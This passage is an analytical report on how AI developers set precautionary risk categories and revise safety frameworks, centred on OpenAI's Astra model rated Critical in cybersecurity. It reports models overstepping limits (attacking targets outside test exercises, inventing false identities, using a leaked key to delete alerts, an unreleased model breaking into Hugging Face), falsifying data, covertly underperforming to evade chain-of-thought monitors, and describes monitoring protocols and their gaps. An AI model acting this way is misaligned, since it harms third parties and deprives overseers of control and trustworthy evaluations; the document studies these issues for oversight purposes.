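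Precaution also makes the label less informative. If OpenAI treats a model as High in biology, the model may have helped novices in a realistic trial, or it may only have scored too well for OpenAI to rule out that it could help them. The safeguards may be the same in both cases, but a government estimating the danger would want to know which it was.

A company can also take some of the precautions without changing the category. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic said that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for automating the work of an entry-level AI researcher, but that ruling this out with confidence was becoming harder and required more subjective assessments than it would like. If the model had crossed the threshold, Anthropic would have had to identify the most immediate risks of the model pursuing its own goals and explain how it had reduced them. Anthropic published a report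 on the risk of sabotage anyway, as it had promised when it launched the previous model.

### Claude Opus 4

The first prominent case of precautionary classification began before the model in question was finished. Anthropic had judged that an earlier model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, was below its threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons by a sufficient margin. A model reaches this threshold if it can significantly help people with basic scientific training to obtain, produce or deploy such weapons. But 3.7 Sonnet had improved on some tasks related to biological weapons, and Anthropic expected its successors to be near the threshold soon.

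According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the company decided after that launch to apply stronger protections to its next most advanced model even if it hadn't established that they were necessary. It wanted the protections ready before it needed them and expected to have to improve them through use.

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 under AI Safety Level 3, its first use of that level. The model had clearly outperformed Claude 3.7 Sonnet in several weapons-related tests. It did better on tasks about acquiring viruses, used tools better, and behaved more worryingly when experts tried to get dangerous help from it. Some outside testers reported that it performed "qualitatively differently" from any model they had tested before.

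The weapons tests in Anthropic's system card also covered long virology tasks and ways to evade the screening of DNA orders. In one trial, people drew up plans for acquiring a biological weapon, and those using Opus 4 scored about two and a half times as high as those with only the internet. Anthropic considered this so close to its level of concern that it could not rule out that the model had crossed the threshold. Claude Sonnet 4, a smaller model released at the same time, improved more modestly and stayed at Level 2.

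In TIME's *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*, Jared Kaplan of Anthropic said the model was close enough to being risky that the company couldn't rule the danger out, though Anthropic wasn't claiming to know the model was risky.

The early preparation probably made this decision much easier, because Anthropic could apply the stronger protections after the test results came in without delaying the launch for long. A company with a finished model and no safeguards would have had to choose between postponing the release and finding a reason to put the model below the threshold. The case supports starting work on safeguards when a forecast suggests they will be needed. It doesn't show what Anthropic would have done if the test results had been unexpected.

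### ChatGPT agent

OpenAI took a similar approach two months later. It wrote in 2026 that its models had been approaching the High threshold for biology in June 2025, and that it had announced plans to strengthen safeguards, expand testing, work with outside experts and add security controls.

In July 2025, OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, which could browse the web and operate a computer. It was the first model that OpenAI treated as High in biology and chemistry. OpenAI said it had no definitive evidence that the agent could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, but it applied the safeguards for that category as a precaution.

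OpenAI treated later models the same way, and the evidence remained mixed. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) gives results for several of these models. On 108 open-ended questions about laboratory procedures with serious errors, every model scored below 42 percent, the median for 19 scientists with doctorates and at least a year of laboratory experience. On 350 virology questions, some of the same models scored well above the median expert's 22.1 percent.

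These results can't settle whether the models cross the threshold, because the threshold concerns help for novices. A novice with no expert to ask could still find a model very useful even if it is worse than an expert at correcting a procedure. But a model that beats experts on written questions might be less useful if the novice can't carry out its instructions. OpenAI would need trials with novices doing laboratory work to test more directly how much the models help them.

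### GPT-5.3-Codex

In February 2026, OpenAI treated a model as High in cybersecurity for the first time. In the system card for the previous model, GPT-5.2-Codex, OpenAI had judged that model to be below High but expected others to cross the threshold soon.

OpenAI had studied past cyber incidents that involved severe harm and found that each required the attackers to find advanced flaws, carry out an attack from start to finish, and do so consistently enough to spread the damage or avoid discovery. It used one benchmark for each skill, and GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model to pass all three.

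OpenAI considers passing all three tests necessary but not sufficient for High. Capture-the-flag challenges test isolated skills, and CVE-Bench covers only flaws in web applications. The simulated networks in Cyber Range are tidier and less well defended than real ones. OpenAI therefore concluded only that it couldn't rule out High.

The table compares the new model with the previous one. The last four rows come from Irregular, a security company that tested a nearly finished version.

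| Test | GPT-5.2-Codex | GPT-5.3-Codex |
|---|---|---|
| Professional capture-the-flag challenges | – | About the same |
| CVE-Bench (flaws in web applications) | 87% | 90% |
| Cyber Range (attacks on simulated networks) | 8 of 15 scenarios | 12 of 15 scenarios |
| Network attacks | 68% | 86% |
| Finding and exploiting flaws | 75% | 72% |
| Evading detection | 52% | 53% |
| CyScenarioBench (long attacks with several stages) | – | None solved |

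The clearest improvement in OpenAI's own tests was on Cyber Range. CVE-Bench was supposed to measure consistency, but the difference of three percentage points could easily be chance, because OpenAI ran 34 challenges three times each and three points is only about three of those 102 attempts.

A different limitation of Cyber Range is that it measures a model's best performance more than its reliability. A model passes a scenario if it succeeds at least once in 16 attempts, so a model that succeeds in only 5 percent of attempts has a 56 percent chance of passing.

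Some of the individual successes were more informative than the total. In one scenario, the model had to detect that a server was running a modified program, find a copy of the program, work out how it functioned and use a flaw in it to take over the server. Earlier models had succeeded only when testers gave them the exact memory addresses they needed.

In another scenario, GPT-5.3-Codex set off too many alerts. It then found a key that the testers had accidentally left in a log, used it to delete the alerts and completed the task. After OpenAI corrected the mistake, the model failed the scenario. Failure is the right score, but the original success is still evidence of a dangerous ability, because real administrators also leave keys in logs.

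Irregular's results were less alarming. The model got much better at attacking networks, but not at finding flaws or evading detection, and it solved none of the long attacks. The comparison is rough because Irregular used different software to run the two models. Overall, the evidence justified a precaution but didn't establish that the model had reached High.

OpenAI's public statements blurred this distinction. Fortune (2026) reported that the company's blog post said OpenAI lacked definitive evidence that the model could fully automate cyberattacks. But CEO Sam Altman called the model the first that "hits 'high' for cybersecurity". A reader of Altman's post would reasonably have thought that OpenAI had confirmed this ability.

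### Google's warning level

Google uses an alert threshold as an intermediate step for cases like these. In 2025, it announced that Gemini 2.5 Pro had passed the alert threshold for cyberattacks but hadn't reached the critical level. Google thought a revised model might reach that level within a few months, so it sped up its work on safeguards and planned to test more often.

Google's label is more informative than a precautionary High because it separates a model that may soon be dangerous from one that already is. But it allows the company to release the model before the safeguards for the critical level are in place. This is reasonable if tests can show that the model is still below that level; otherwise, applying the safeguards immediately is safer.

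### Moving a model to a lower category

A company that raises a category as a precaution may later find that it didn't need to. Anthropic said in May 2025 that it was still testing Claude Opus 4 and might return it to Level 2 protections if it proved to be below the threshold.

To lower the risk level again, Anthropic would need the evidence it lacked when it raised it. Better tests might provide that evidence, but a company has little reason to spend months on an old model once the safeguards are running and a stronger model needs testing. A precautionary category is therefore likely to last, whether or not it was correct.

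One drawback, which Anthropic acknowledged, is that its new safeguards would sometimes block legitimate questions. A company that could never lower a category might also hesitate to raise one. When a company raises a model's category as a precaution, it would be useful to set a date for reviewing that decision and to publish the result.

Categories can also pass from one model to another. OpenAI generally doesn't require additional safety measures for a model that it has fine-tuned, compressed or distilled (trained to imitate a larger model) from one that was below High. It makes an exception if it has reason to expect a significant increase in ability. The general rule saves a lot of testing, but the exception matters because a small amount of fine-tuning can sometimes make a model much more capable.

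A model can lose its risk category without new evidence or any change in its abilities if the company revises its risk framework. OpenAI rated its o1 model "medium" for persuasion in 2024. In April 2025, it removed the low and medium levels from its framework, explaining that they had played no practical role in its safety work. It also dropped persuasion as a category because the risk didn't fit its definition of severe harm.

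### When a rival releases a similar model

OpenAI's framework also lets the company reduce the safeguards for a category without changing the category. This marginal-risk clause applies if another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards. The reasoning is that strict controls on OpenAI's model achieve less if an attacker can get the same help elsewhere.

OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened. It can then adjust its requirements only if it judges that doing so won't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must publicly acknowledge the change, keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and share information to support that claim.

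Suppose a rival releases a model that can automate cyberattacks and lets anyone use it without an identity check. OpenAI could relax its own identity checks, but it couldn't remove all its protections. It would also have to consider whether its model was more reliable, cheaper or easier to use than the rival's. If so, releasing it with weaker safeguards could still add to the danger, even though both models were in the same risk category.

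The critique of the 2025 framework is fairly positive about this clause. It praises the promise to remain more protective than the rival, but expresses doubt that OpenAI will keep that promise. It also suggests that the clause could make it easier for the company to admit that its safeguards are inadequate. That would be valuable, since a company with no permitted way to lower its standards might lower them quietly.

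The clause's public conditions may matter less than they seem, because the Safety Advisory Group already considers the risk from other companies' models when it judges whether safeguards are sufficient. The framework doesn't require OpenAI to announce how much that risk affected an ordinary decision. A rival's release could therefore lead the group to accept weaker safeguards without anyone formally using the clause.

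Anthropic's policy contained a similar provision from October 2024 until the 2026 rewrite. These provisions allow a company to lower its safeguards because of another company's actions without breaking its own rules.

### Changing the rules as models approach them

At OpenAI, the people who decide whether a model has crossed a threshold can also change the threshold. The Safety Advisory Group reviews proposed changes to the Preparedness Framework and makes a recommendation. Leadership then decides, as it does for a release.

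The process for OpenAI's legal framework is somewhat stricter. OpenAI's lawyers oversee changes, and the company shows any important change to a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board and to the board of its Irish subsidiary. It must publish the changes and the reasons for them within 30 days. This makes a change easier to notice and criticize but doesn't prevent it.

Timing alone can't show that a company changed its rules in bad faith. Critics object that companies loosen their rules just when the rules would begin to constrain them, but there are innocent reasons for this pattern too. A company learns the most about a threshold when a model gets close to it, and a rule written years earlier may turn out to measure the wrong thing. It is more useful to ask what the old rule would have required and whether the new one achieves the same purpose.

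Anthropic's first year under its policy gives some small examples. In October 2024, Anthropic disclosed that it had finished one round of tests three days late, and that its tests in one area hadn't been designed to establish the sixfold safety buffer it had promised. It argued that the lapses had posed minimal risk, which may well be right, and it deserves credit for disclosing them. But it responded by loosening both commitments, lengthening the interval between tests and dropping the fixed buffer.

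In April 2025, OpenAI hadn't yet specified which safeguards a model at its Critical level would need. Its rule was to halt development of any such model until it had, and it expected to update the framework before any model reached that level. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reports that OpenAI announced the rewrite in August 2026. By then, OpenAI had concluded that Astra might have reached Critical, and another unreleased model had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

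OpenAI was therefore working out its standards for the highest category while it had a model that might belong there. A company in that position already knows which rules would delay its next product. The new rules could still be stricter. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published that September, argued that developers should have to document the safety of a frontier reinforcement learning run before continuing it.

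### The dispute over ASL-4

The argument became public when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4. In its first policy, from September 2023, Anthropic defined AI Safety Levels 2 and 3 and promised to define Level 4 by the time it reached Level 3. *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments* pointed out that the company was now treating a model as Level 3 but had not publicly defined Level 4 in its latest policy. Anthropic still said it had ruled out the need for Level 4 protections for Opus 4.

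An Anthropic spokesperson answered that the 2023 policy was outdated. A revision in October 2024 had redefined the levels as increasingly strict sets of safety measures.

Anthropic could rule out Level 4 for Opus 4 without having defined that level. In March 2025, the company had described the abilities that would require protections beyond Level 3, such as giving substantial help to a moderately well-funded government weapons program. It could therefore test whether Opus 4 had those abilities without deciding which protections they would require.

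It doesn't fully answer the criticism, though. Under the 2023 promise, Anthropic would know what the next level required before its models came close to needing it. Describing the dangerous abilities achieved only part of that. If a test had shown Opus 4 to be above the higher threshold, Anthropic would still have had to work out the protections with a finished model waiting for release. The company had changed the promise openly and seven months in advance, so it hadn't broken the policy in force. But people who had relied on the original promise had good reason to feel they had lost something.

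Anthropic made another change on 14 May 2025, about a week before the launch. Level 3 security already didn't require protection against highly sophisticated insiders working for a foreign government. Version 2.2 extended this exemption to all sophisticated insiders and all insiders working for a government. Sophisticated insiders are among the people best placed to steal a model's weights. Anthropic called the revision minor, but it reduced what Level 3 security required just before the company first had to meet it.

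Some changes from the same period made the rules stricter. In March, Anthropic added the threshold for government weapons programs and split its threshold for automated AI research into two levels. It also promised to re-examine its thresholds whenever it moved to a new set of safeguards. OpenAI's framework of April 2025 added protections against misaligned models inside the company, which the critique of that framework described as a real improvement. The companies' rules have become looser in some places and stricter in others, so the number of changes is a poor measure of how strict they have become. A change matters most if it would have altered a decision about a model the company already had.

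### Anthropic's rewrite of February 2026

Version 3 of Anthropic's policy took effect on 24 February 2026, two weeks after the company wrote that it was getting harder to rule out that Opus 4.6 had reached the research threshold. Under the old policy, Anthropic promised to hold back dangerous models that lacked adequate protections. The new version separates what Anthropic plans to do on its own from what it thinks the whole industry should do.

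One of Anthropic's two main arguments for the change was that the science of testing couldn't support the old thresholds. A model might be neither clearly safe nor clearly dangerous, and the company could spend months arguing over its category without learning much about the risk. A Risk Report can describe that uncertainty and cover all the company's deployed models together.

The other concerned competition. If Anthropic stopped and less careful companies continued, those companies would set the pace of development, and Anthropic would have less influence over safety research and government policy. One company might also be unable to meet some of the old policy's higher standards without government help.

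Critics can accept that the tests were inadequate and still reject the conclusion. Under the old policy, uncertainty counted against the model, so weak tests led to stronger protections. Anthropic removed that rule just as uncertainty was becoming normal. It could have replaced the tests with written arguments and outside review, and still required more safeguards when the arguments and review were inconclusive.

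The argument from competition is harder to dismiss, because a pause by one company might achieve very little. But Anthropic already had competitors when it promised in 2023 to pause if necessary. Such a promise is most valuable when pausing would hurt the company, and other companies and governments can't rely on it if it lapses whenever rivals continue.

In April 2026, Anthropic added a sentence to the policy clarifying that it could still pause development when the policy didn't require it. This addresses the fear that the company had ruled out pausing, but any company can choose to pause. Under the old policy, employees and the public could know in advance when Anthropic would have to pause.

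The new policy is stronger on outside scrutiny, especially since the trust gained its powers over external review later that month. Reviewers can show that a Risk Report's reasoning is poor, as METR did with the survey of Anthropic's employees. Whether this makes up for the lost requirement depends on what Anthropic does when a reviewer disagrees with its conclusion about a model it wants to release.

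## OpenAI's Astra: a change of category during development

OpenAI raised Astra's cybersecurity category in two steps before releasing the model as GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. On 7 August, it announced that it couldn't rule out that Astra was Critical, and on 1 September it concluded that it was. OpenAI had rated Astra's predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, as High.

### The first warning

OpenAI took the first step after a few days of internal tests showed large improvements in programming and hacking. On the night of 6 August, it decided, based on these results and experts' assessments, that it couldn't rule out the Critical category. It told the public the next day.

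This resembled OpenAI's earlier precautionary decisions about ChatGPT agent and GPT-5.3-Codex, but it had a larger practical effect. A High model needs most of its protections before release, while a Critical one needs them during development. OpenAI therefore had to change how its staff trained and used Astra while the model was unfinished.

According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, a White House official said that OpenAI had voluntarily told the administration about the delay. Axios thought OpenAI could be the first leading AI company to commit to slowing work on one of its own models because of cyber concerns. Earlier that week, Michael Dalton of OpenAI had said at a security conference that the company was already "consciously slowing down research to enhance security".

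### Paused training

The earlier slowdown was instead a response to another unreleased OpenAI model breaking into Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI paused frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could run code or use tools with internet access. It said on 18 August that it had soon restored a more limited and secure way to run code, then reviewed the other workloads one at a time.

The company also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, including some of Astra's training. Its posts give no exact dates, but on 18 August it wrote about this pause in the past tense. If the two weeks had ended by then, they began by 4 August, before OpenAI reached its conclusion about Astra. The breach probably caused this pause, and the suspicion about Astra then made it harder to restart work. OpenAI stressed to reporters that its new measures weren't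 simply a reaction to the breach, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported that the company had also shifted resources towards safety.

OpenAI waited longer to restart its largest planned reinforcement learning run, which was for future versions of Astra, because it wanted stricter safety and security requirements for the training environment first. It restarted the run on 28 August but was still holding back some smaller experimental runs on 1 September.

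The table shows what OpenAI changed at each point.

| Date | OpenAI's view of Astra | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| 7 August | Cannot rule out Critical | Isolated test environments; restricted network and tool access; stronger protection and encryption of the weights; a pause on Astra work that didn't meet the new standard; monitoring whenever Astra used tools |
| 18 August | Cannot rule out Critical | Stronger barriers between research workloads, the internet and internal networks; constant testing of those barriers with simulated attacks; alignment training at more stages; largest run still on hold |
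| 1 to 3 September | Critical | Advanced cyber abilities limited to a small group of testers; more refusals for higher-risk accounts; monitoring of customers' tool use |

Some Astra training and testing met the new requirements and continued. On 18 August, OpenAI still had to move a significant number of other workloads to safer environments. It moved safety and alignment work first.

The monitoring was probably the most expensive change. Small detectors check the model's internal activity at every token and pass anything suspicious to larger automated investigators, which examine the model's reasoning and actions. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of the system flagging a concern. In the most serious cases, the alert goes to the safety, security and research teams. If they can't establish within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, they are expected to pause the activity.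 OpenAI estimated that the monitoring adds roughly 20 percent to the computing cost of the monitored work.

A model could therefore continue for about an hour after the system detects a problem. Astra took 29 hours to build the browser attack described below, so staff could probably interrupt a similar attack if the monitors detected it early. However, an hour's delay is much too long to stop a model from copying a file to the wrong place.

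Before these changes, OpenAI had mainly monitored frontier training runs and its staff's use of frontier models, and had not monitored some tool use. Constantin reports that OpenAI admitted it hadn't been monitoring the model that escaped. Astra may have had its hacking abilities for some time before 6 August, while OpenAI's monitoring still had these gaps.

### The evidence for Critical

A model reaches OpenAI's Critical threshold in cybersecurity if it meets either of two conditions. The first is that it can produce working zero-day exploits of every severity for "many hardened real-world critical systems" without human intervention. A zero-day exploit is a way to break in using a software flaw that the software's makers don't yet know about. The second condition is that the model can devise and carry out "end-to-end novel strategies for cyberattacks against hardened targets" given only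 a general goal.

Astra's most striking score, 100 percent on ExploitBench, is also some of the weakest evidence. ExploitBench contains 41 known flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. For each flaw, the model receives the source code, a short description of the flaw and the fix, and has to turn the flaw into an attack. The test therefore covers the second half of the first condition but not the search for unknown flaws. It also doesn't use a complete browser.

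The scoring is also generous. A model gets full credit for a flaw if any one of five attempts takes full control of the program. A model that succeeds in 60 percent of its attempts on every flaw would have about a two-in-three chance of a perfect score, because (1 − 0.4⁵)⁴¹ is about 0.66.

OpenAI also suspected contamination. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, then took control using a different published flaw it recalled. This shows that Astra could sometimes pass by recalling an old flaw, though that ability might still be useful to an attacker, since many people run old software.

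OpenAI therefore built an internal version with 20 high-severity V8 flaws that became public between June and August 2026, after Astra's training data ended. Astra took full control much more often than GPT-5.6 Sol and wrote far fewer tokens. It also found two flaws that weren't publicly known and used them in an attack. These two discoveries were better evidence for the first condition than the score, because OpenAI had designed the test around known flaws. Since the set includes flaws from August, OpenAI probably finished it around the time of the first warning or later.

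OpenAI's own security experts ran the test that most closely matched the threshold. They asked Astra to find unknown flaws in a widely used browser and a widely used operating system, both hardened against attack, and to break in. Astra had the source code, ordinary research tools, web access and up to 64 copies of itself working as assistants. The experts supervised for safety and checked the results, but weren't allowed to suggest ideas or steer the research.

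After 29 hours, Astra had built an attack that escaped the browser's protective sandbox and ran commands on the computer. The experts then discovered that this copy of the browser lacked some of the protections in the public version. They asked Astra to adapt the attack to the public version, which took another 12 hours. On the operating system, Astra took less than 12 hours to turn an ordinary user's account into one with full control.

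These tests support most of the first condition. Astra found the flaws itself, the targets were real and well protected, and the experts contributed no technical ideas. The experts did intervene slightly by asking Astra to try again with the official browser, but this gave it no information beyond the change of target. The operating system attack works only if the attacker already has an account on the machine.

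The "many" part is harder to establish from one browser and one operating system. OpenAI has good reason to withhold the products' names while people may still be running unpatched copies, but without the names outsiders can't judge how hard the targets were.

There is less evidence for the second condition. The experts gave Astra only a general goal, but they chose the target and supplied its source code. Breaking into a particular organization would also require choosing a way in, moving between machines and avoiding the organization's defenders. OpenAI doesn't specify which condition Astra met, but its description of the finding, that Astra can break into many well-protected systems "without a person guiding each step", matches the first condition.

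The evidence is strong that Astra can break into some hardened systems, but weaker that it can break into many. OpenAI was still right to call it Critical, because someone with a working attack on one widely used browser can threaten an enormous number of people. A company that waited for ten more such attacks before adding safeguards would learn little that it needed to know.

OpenAI also tested Astra on Sandbox Bench, a set of 22 challenges based on the kinds of software found in OpenAI's internal systems. All but one of the challenges involve previously unknown flaws. Astra succeeded at 10, while GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded at one. OpenAI says it doesn't rely on this software alone to contain its models, because further barriers surround it. But the result supports requiring protections during development, since a model could attack the software around it long before release.

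### What outside testers found

The security company Irregular tested Astra without access to the public internet. In its FrontierCyber tests, a model must find and exploit flaws in real software and hardware. Astra solved two and a half times as many as GPT-5.6 Sol. It found previously unknown flaws in browsers, mobile phones and cloud databases, including one that let a stranger read and change any data in a widely used database system.

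The table lists these results alongside some of OpenAI's own. Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check* gives the score for ExploitGym, which consists of 869 known flaws and gives no credit for partial progress.

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | Astra |
|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | – | 100% |
| ExploitGym | – | 42.4% |
| SRE-Bench (working out how software functions without its source code), best of four attempts | 68.7% | 99.2% |
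| Sandbox Bench | 1 of 22 | 10 of 22 |
| FrontierCyber (Irregular) | 34 of 226 | 86 of 226 |
| Hardest FrontierCyber challenges (Irregular) | 0 of 7 | 0 of 7 |
| CyScenarioBench, long attacks solved at least once (Irregular) | 6 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| CyScenarioBench, average success rate (Irregular) | 27% | 59% |

The long attacks are the best outside evidence for the second condition. GPT-5.3-Codex had solved none of them in February. Astra did not improve similarly at avoiding detection, scoring 52 percent compared with 53 percent for GPT-5.3-Codex. This weakness matters because attackers in the past incidents OpenAI studied needed to be consistent enough to spread the damage or avoid discovery.

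Irregular also saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, which seems to conflict with what OpenAI's experts found. OpenAI doesn't explain the difference in its system card. Irregular may have used a stricter definition of "fully hardened", or Astra may have needed the web access, many assistants and long hours that OpenAI gave it. If the second explanation is right, OpenAI's result should count for more, because a well-funded attacker could provide the same resources.

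The seven hardest challenges are too few to be conclusive. If Astra had an independent 35 percent chance of solving each one, it would fail all seven about 5 percent of the time.

The UK AI Security Institute tested how Astra would behave during difficult hacking exercises. In its simulations, previous attempts had failed and internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. When the instructions didn't mention whether the internet was off limits, Astra attacked targets outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs. It wrote malicious code for other people's software projects and invented false identities to get the code accepted. When the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly, Astra attacked outside targets in 2 of 500 runs.

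The institute cautioned that Astra often suspected the environment was simulated, so it might behave differently in a real one. Even so, the result weakens one of OpenAI's most reassuring findings. In OpenAI's test, Astra never attacked a planted target outside its assignment, while GPT-5.6 Sol did so 55.4 percent of the time. OpenAI later added a warning to the system card that a score of zero on this test doesn't establish that Astra would respect every boundary.

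Apollo Research, which studies deception by AI models, had only three days to test Astra. In one task, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol. But at the two highest reasoning settings, 41 and 51 percent of Astra's samples included a remark that it was being tested. Apollo concluded that the low rate of bad behavior wasn't substantial evidence either way.

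### Checkpoints, forecasts and alarm levels

OpenAI doesn't specify in its system card which checkpoint it used for its cyber tests. It does say that, among outside testers, Apollo tested a near-final version, and the nonprofit SecureBio tested a pre-release checkpoint and a version without the usual refusals. For some cyber results, OpenAI says Astra had the settings for vetted security workers, which describes the safeguards but not the stage of training.

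OpenAI evidently does test unfinished models. It reports that some interim checkpoints cheated on a biology test by using the name of a setting, which included "single_true" and so revealed that only one answer was correct. It also reports that Astra's ability to control what it writes in its chain of thought increased during reinforcement learning. A similar record of cyber scores would help show whether Astra's hacking ability grew gradually or jumped, and how long OpenAI had been running a possibly Critical model without the new protections.

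The system card contains no forecast of Astra's cyber abilities either, though OpenAI may have made one privately. If OpenAI expected a Critical model, it had time to prepare the rules and secure training environments but didn't finish them. If it didn't expect one, the forecasts that help decide when it tests unfinished models were too low. Outsiders can't tell which happened, and the two problems need different remedies.

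OpenAI also gives no indicative threshold for any of Astra's cyber tests, although its framework calls for setting these in advance for automated tests. It does give them for biology, including preliminary alarm levels for four tests of Critical biological ability, none of which Astra reached. In cybersecurity, OpenAI had retired two older tests because models were scoring too close to the maximum, so it based the decision on new tests and expert judgment. Expert judgment was probably the best evidence available, but without an alarm level nobody can check whether OpenAI would have reached the same conclusion about a slightly weaker model.

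Astra also became better at hiding deliberate underperformance. When testers told it to do badly on a test of dangerous knowledge, its score fell from 84.8 to 68.9 percent. When they also told it to avoid detection, a monitor reading its chain of thought detected fewer than 11 percent of the questions it failed on purpose, compared with nearly all of GPT-5.6 Sol's. OpenAI concluded that it probably couldn't reliably catch Astra if the model underperformed covertly.

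This doesn't cast doubt on the Critical finding, because a model can't fake a working attack by trying less hard. It matters more for OpenAI's judgments that Astra wasn't Critical in biology or High in AI self-improvement, because both depend partly on low scores. There is no evidence that Astra underperformed on those tests without instructions to do so, but OpenAI is now less able to rule it out.

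### The release

Two days would have been far too little time to prepare safeguards for a Critical model, but OpenAI had started almost four weeks earlier, when it first suspected it might need them. The August warning had a much larger effect than the September finding. Anthropic's early preparations for Claude Opus 4 followed the same pattern.

The most important restriction at release was on advanced hacking. OpenAI first gave access to a small group of testers and planned to extend it through Daybreak Blue, its program for vetted defenders. Astra completed 2.4 percent of requests for a working exploit demonstration with ordinary access and 92 percent with Daybreak Blue. According to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*, the company acknowledged that these limits would also prevent some legitimate work by agencies and businesses trying to fix their own systems.

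Astra also refused 91.5 percent of a set of hacking requests written to get around safety training, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. The comparison somewhat overstates Astra's advantage, because OpenAI had generated these requests to beat earlier models. Other filters would still check the remaining 8.5 percent. Four outside companies looked for ways around the whole system and found none that met OpenAI's criteria for a serious failure. OpenAI's own searches had found some, which it then tried to fix.

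Monitoring was a weaker part of the release. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) acknowledges that Astra reveals less incriminating information in its chain of thought and can sometimes evade the internal monitors when told to. Monitors that also see the model's actions did much better in most tests. OpenAI decided that the release was safe enough because it treats monitoring as a second layer behind the model's alignment. That decision relies heavily on alignment tests that Astra often recognized as tests.

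OpenAI released two smaller models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, on 22 September and rated both High. It developed them with the same types of data and training as Astra but gave them the safeguards it had used for the GPT-5.6 models. A Critical rating for one model therefore doesn't automatically extend to the rest of its family.

### The rule to halt development

Under its April 2025 framework, OpenAI had to "halt further development" of a Critical model until it had specified a Critical standard for safeguards and security controls.

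OpenAI paused some training for two weeks, stopped work that didn't meet its new controls and delayed its largest run, but other work on Astra continued throughout August. Axios reported that the framework required OpenAI to slow development until it had the right safeguards, but the written rule was stricter.

Whether OpenAI broke the rule depends on two questions of interpretation. One is when the rule began to apply. On 7 August, OpenAI had found only that Astra might be Critical, and the instruction to halt covers models that have reached the threshold. The framework also calls for "extreme caution" and extra safeguards for models that OpenAI forecasts will reach the threshold, but it doesn't explicitly require a halt for a model whose category is uncertain. The rule clearly applied by 1 September, four days after OpenAI had restarted its largest run.

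It is also unclear whether OpenAI had specified a Critical standard by then. It restarted the run after putting new safety and security requirements in place. Before release, its Safety Advisory Group reviewed an internal report on the safeguards, and the company's leaders judged them sufficient. The framework requires OpenAI to specify the standard but not to publish it, so OpenAI may have complied. But outsiders can't compare Astra's safeguards with a standard they haven't seen, and the people who judged the safeguards sufficient had also written the requirements during the same few weeks.

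In OpenAI's defense, a complete halt would have stopped alignment research on Astra and any further training to make it refuse dangerous requests, along with the training that made it more capable. Pausing only the insecure work probably achieved most of the rule's purpose. OpenAI would have done better to write that exception into the framework in 2025, when no product depended on it.

*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* pointed out in 2025 that OpenAI hadn't yet worked out how it would respond to Critical abilities.

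The pauses also bear on the dispute over whether a company can slow down alone without falling behind. In February 2026, Anthropic had dropped its commitment to pause, partly because of competition. OpenAI delayed its largest run by several weeks and still released a model that set a record on Epoch's index of general capability. This suggests that a short, partial pause needn't make a company lose its lead, although a six-month pause might.

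### The unfinished rewrite

Axios described the revision OpenAI announced on 18 August as a rewrite of a document that mostly dated from 2023. Jakob Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, told reporters that the company had "an incredible feeling of urgency" to improve standards and prepare for similar models from other developers.

OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, published in May, didn't supply the missing standard. When it came out, OpenAI (2026) said the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" for managing the most serious risks.

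The update therefore didn't come before the first Critical model, although OpenAI had expected in 2025 that it would. The company used the old thresholds to classify Astra on 1 September and justify its release on 3 September. On 28 September, OpenAI wrote that it was still working on a framework to codify its proposed safety documentation for training runs. In November, it described its approach as isolating models during research, testing their alignment and watching them closely during internal use, and protecting against misuse and misalignment after release.

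## How safeguards change with the category

When a developer moves a model to a higher category, it may have to add protection in four places: around the computers where it trains and tests the model, around the stored weights, inside the company where staff use the model, and between the model and the public. All the companies compared here protect the weights and the public release. They differ most over internal use before release, when a model may already be dangerous but only its developer can use it.

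### What each level requires

At OpenAI, the safeguards for a High model depend on the area. A model that is High in cybersecurity needs the same secure weights and protection against misuse as one that is High in biology. It also needs protection against misalignment before large-scale internal use, since a model skilled at hacking could attack OpenAI's own systems. A model that is High only in AI self-improvement needs just the security controls, although OpenAI asks for a misalignment report if the model can carry out long attacks without direction.

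Anthropic's Level 3 consisted of a security standard and a deployment standard. To meet the deployment standard, Anthropic had to show that its protections held up against persistent attempts at misuse. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy required both standards for a model that could help people who have basic training make weapons of mass destruction. For a model that could replace an entry-level researcher, it required the security standard and the written argument about misaligned goals.

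Microsoft rates a model before and after adding safeguards. A model first rated high or critical must be retested and rated low or medium the second time. If Microsoft can't reduce a risk enough, it pauses development and deployment. A Microsoft model with good enough safeguards could therefore end up rated medium, whereas OpenAI's Astra stayed Critical regardless of its safeguards. The second rating wouldn't apply to a stolen copy, because a thief could train the refusals out of it. Microsoft therefore bases its security on the first rating.

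Google may wait until a model reaches one of its levels to choose the specific protections. It recommends a level of security for each, but can accept less if, for example, its security matches what others apply to similar models. For its automated-research levels, Google requires protections before release and before high-risk internal use, but not during further development.

| Level | Stored weights | Training and internal use | Public release |
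|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Level 3 (version 2.2) | Secure against attackers who don't work for a government | Argument about misaligned goals, at the research threshold | Protections that withstand persistent misuse |
| OpenAI, High | Controls that meet the High standard | Protection against misalignment, in cybersecurity | Protection against misuse, in biology and cybersecurity |
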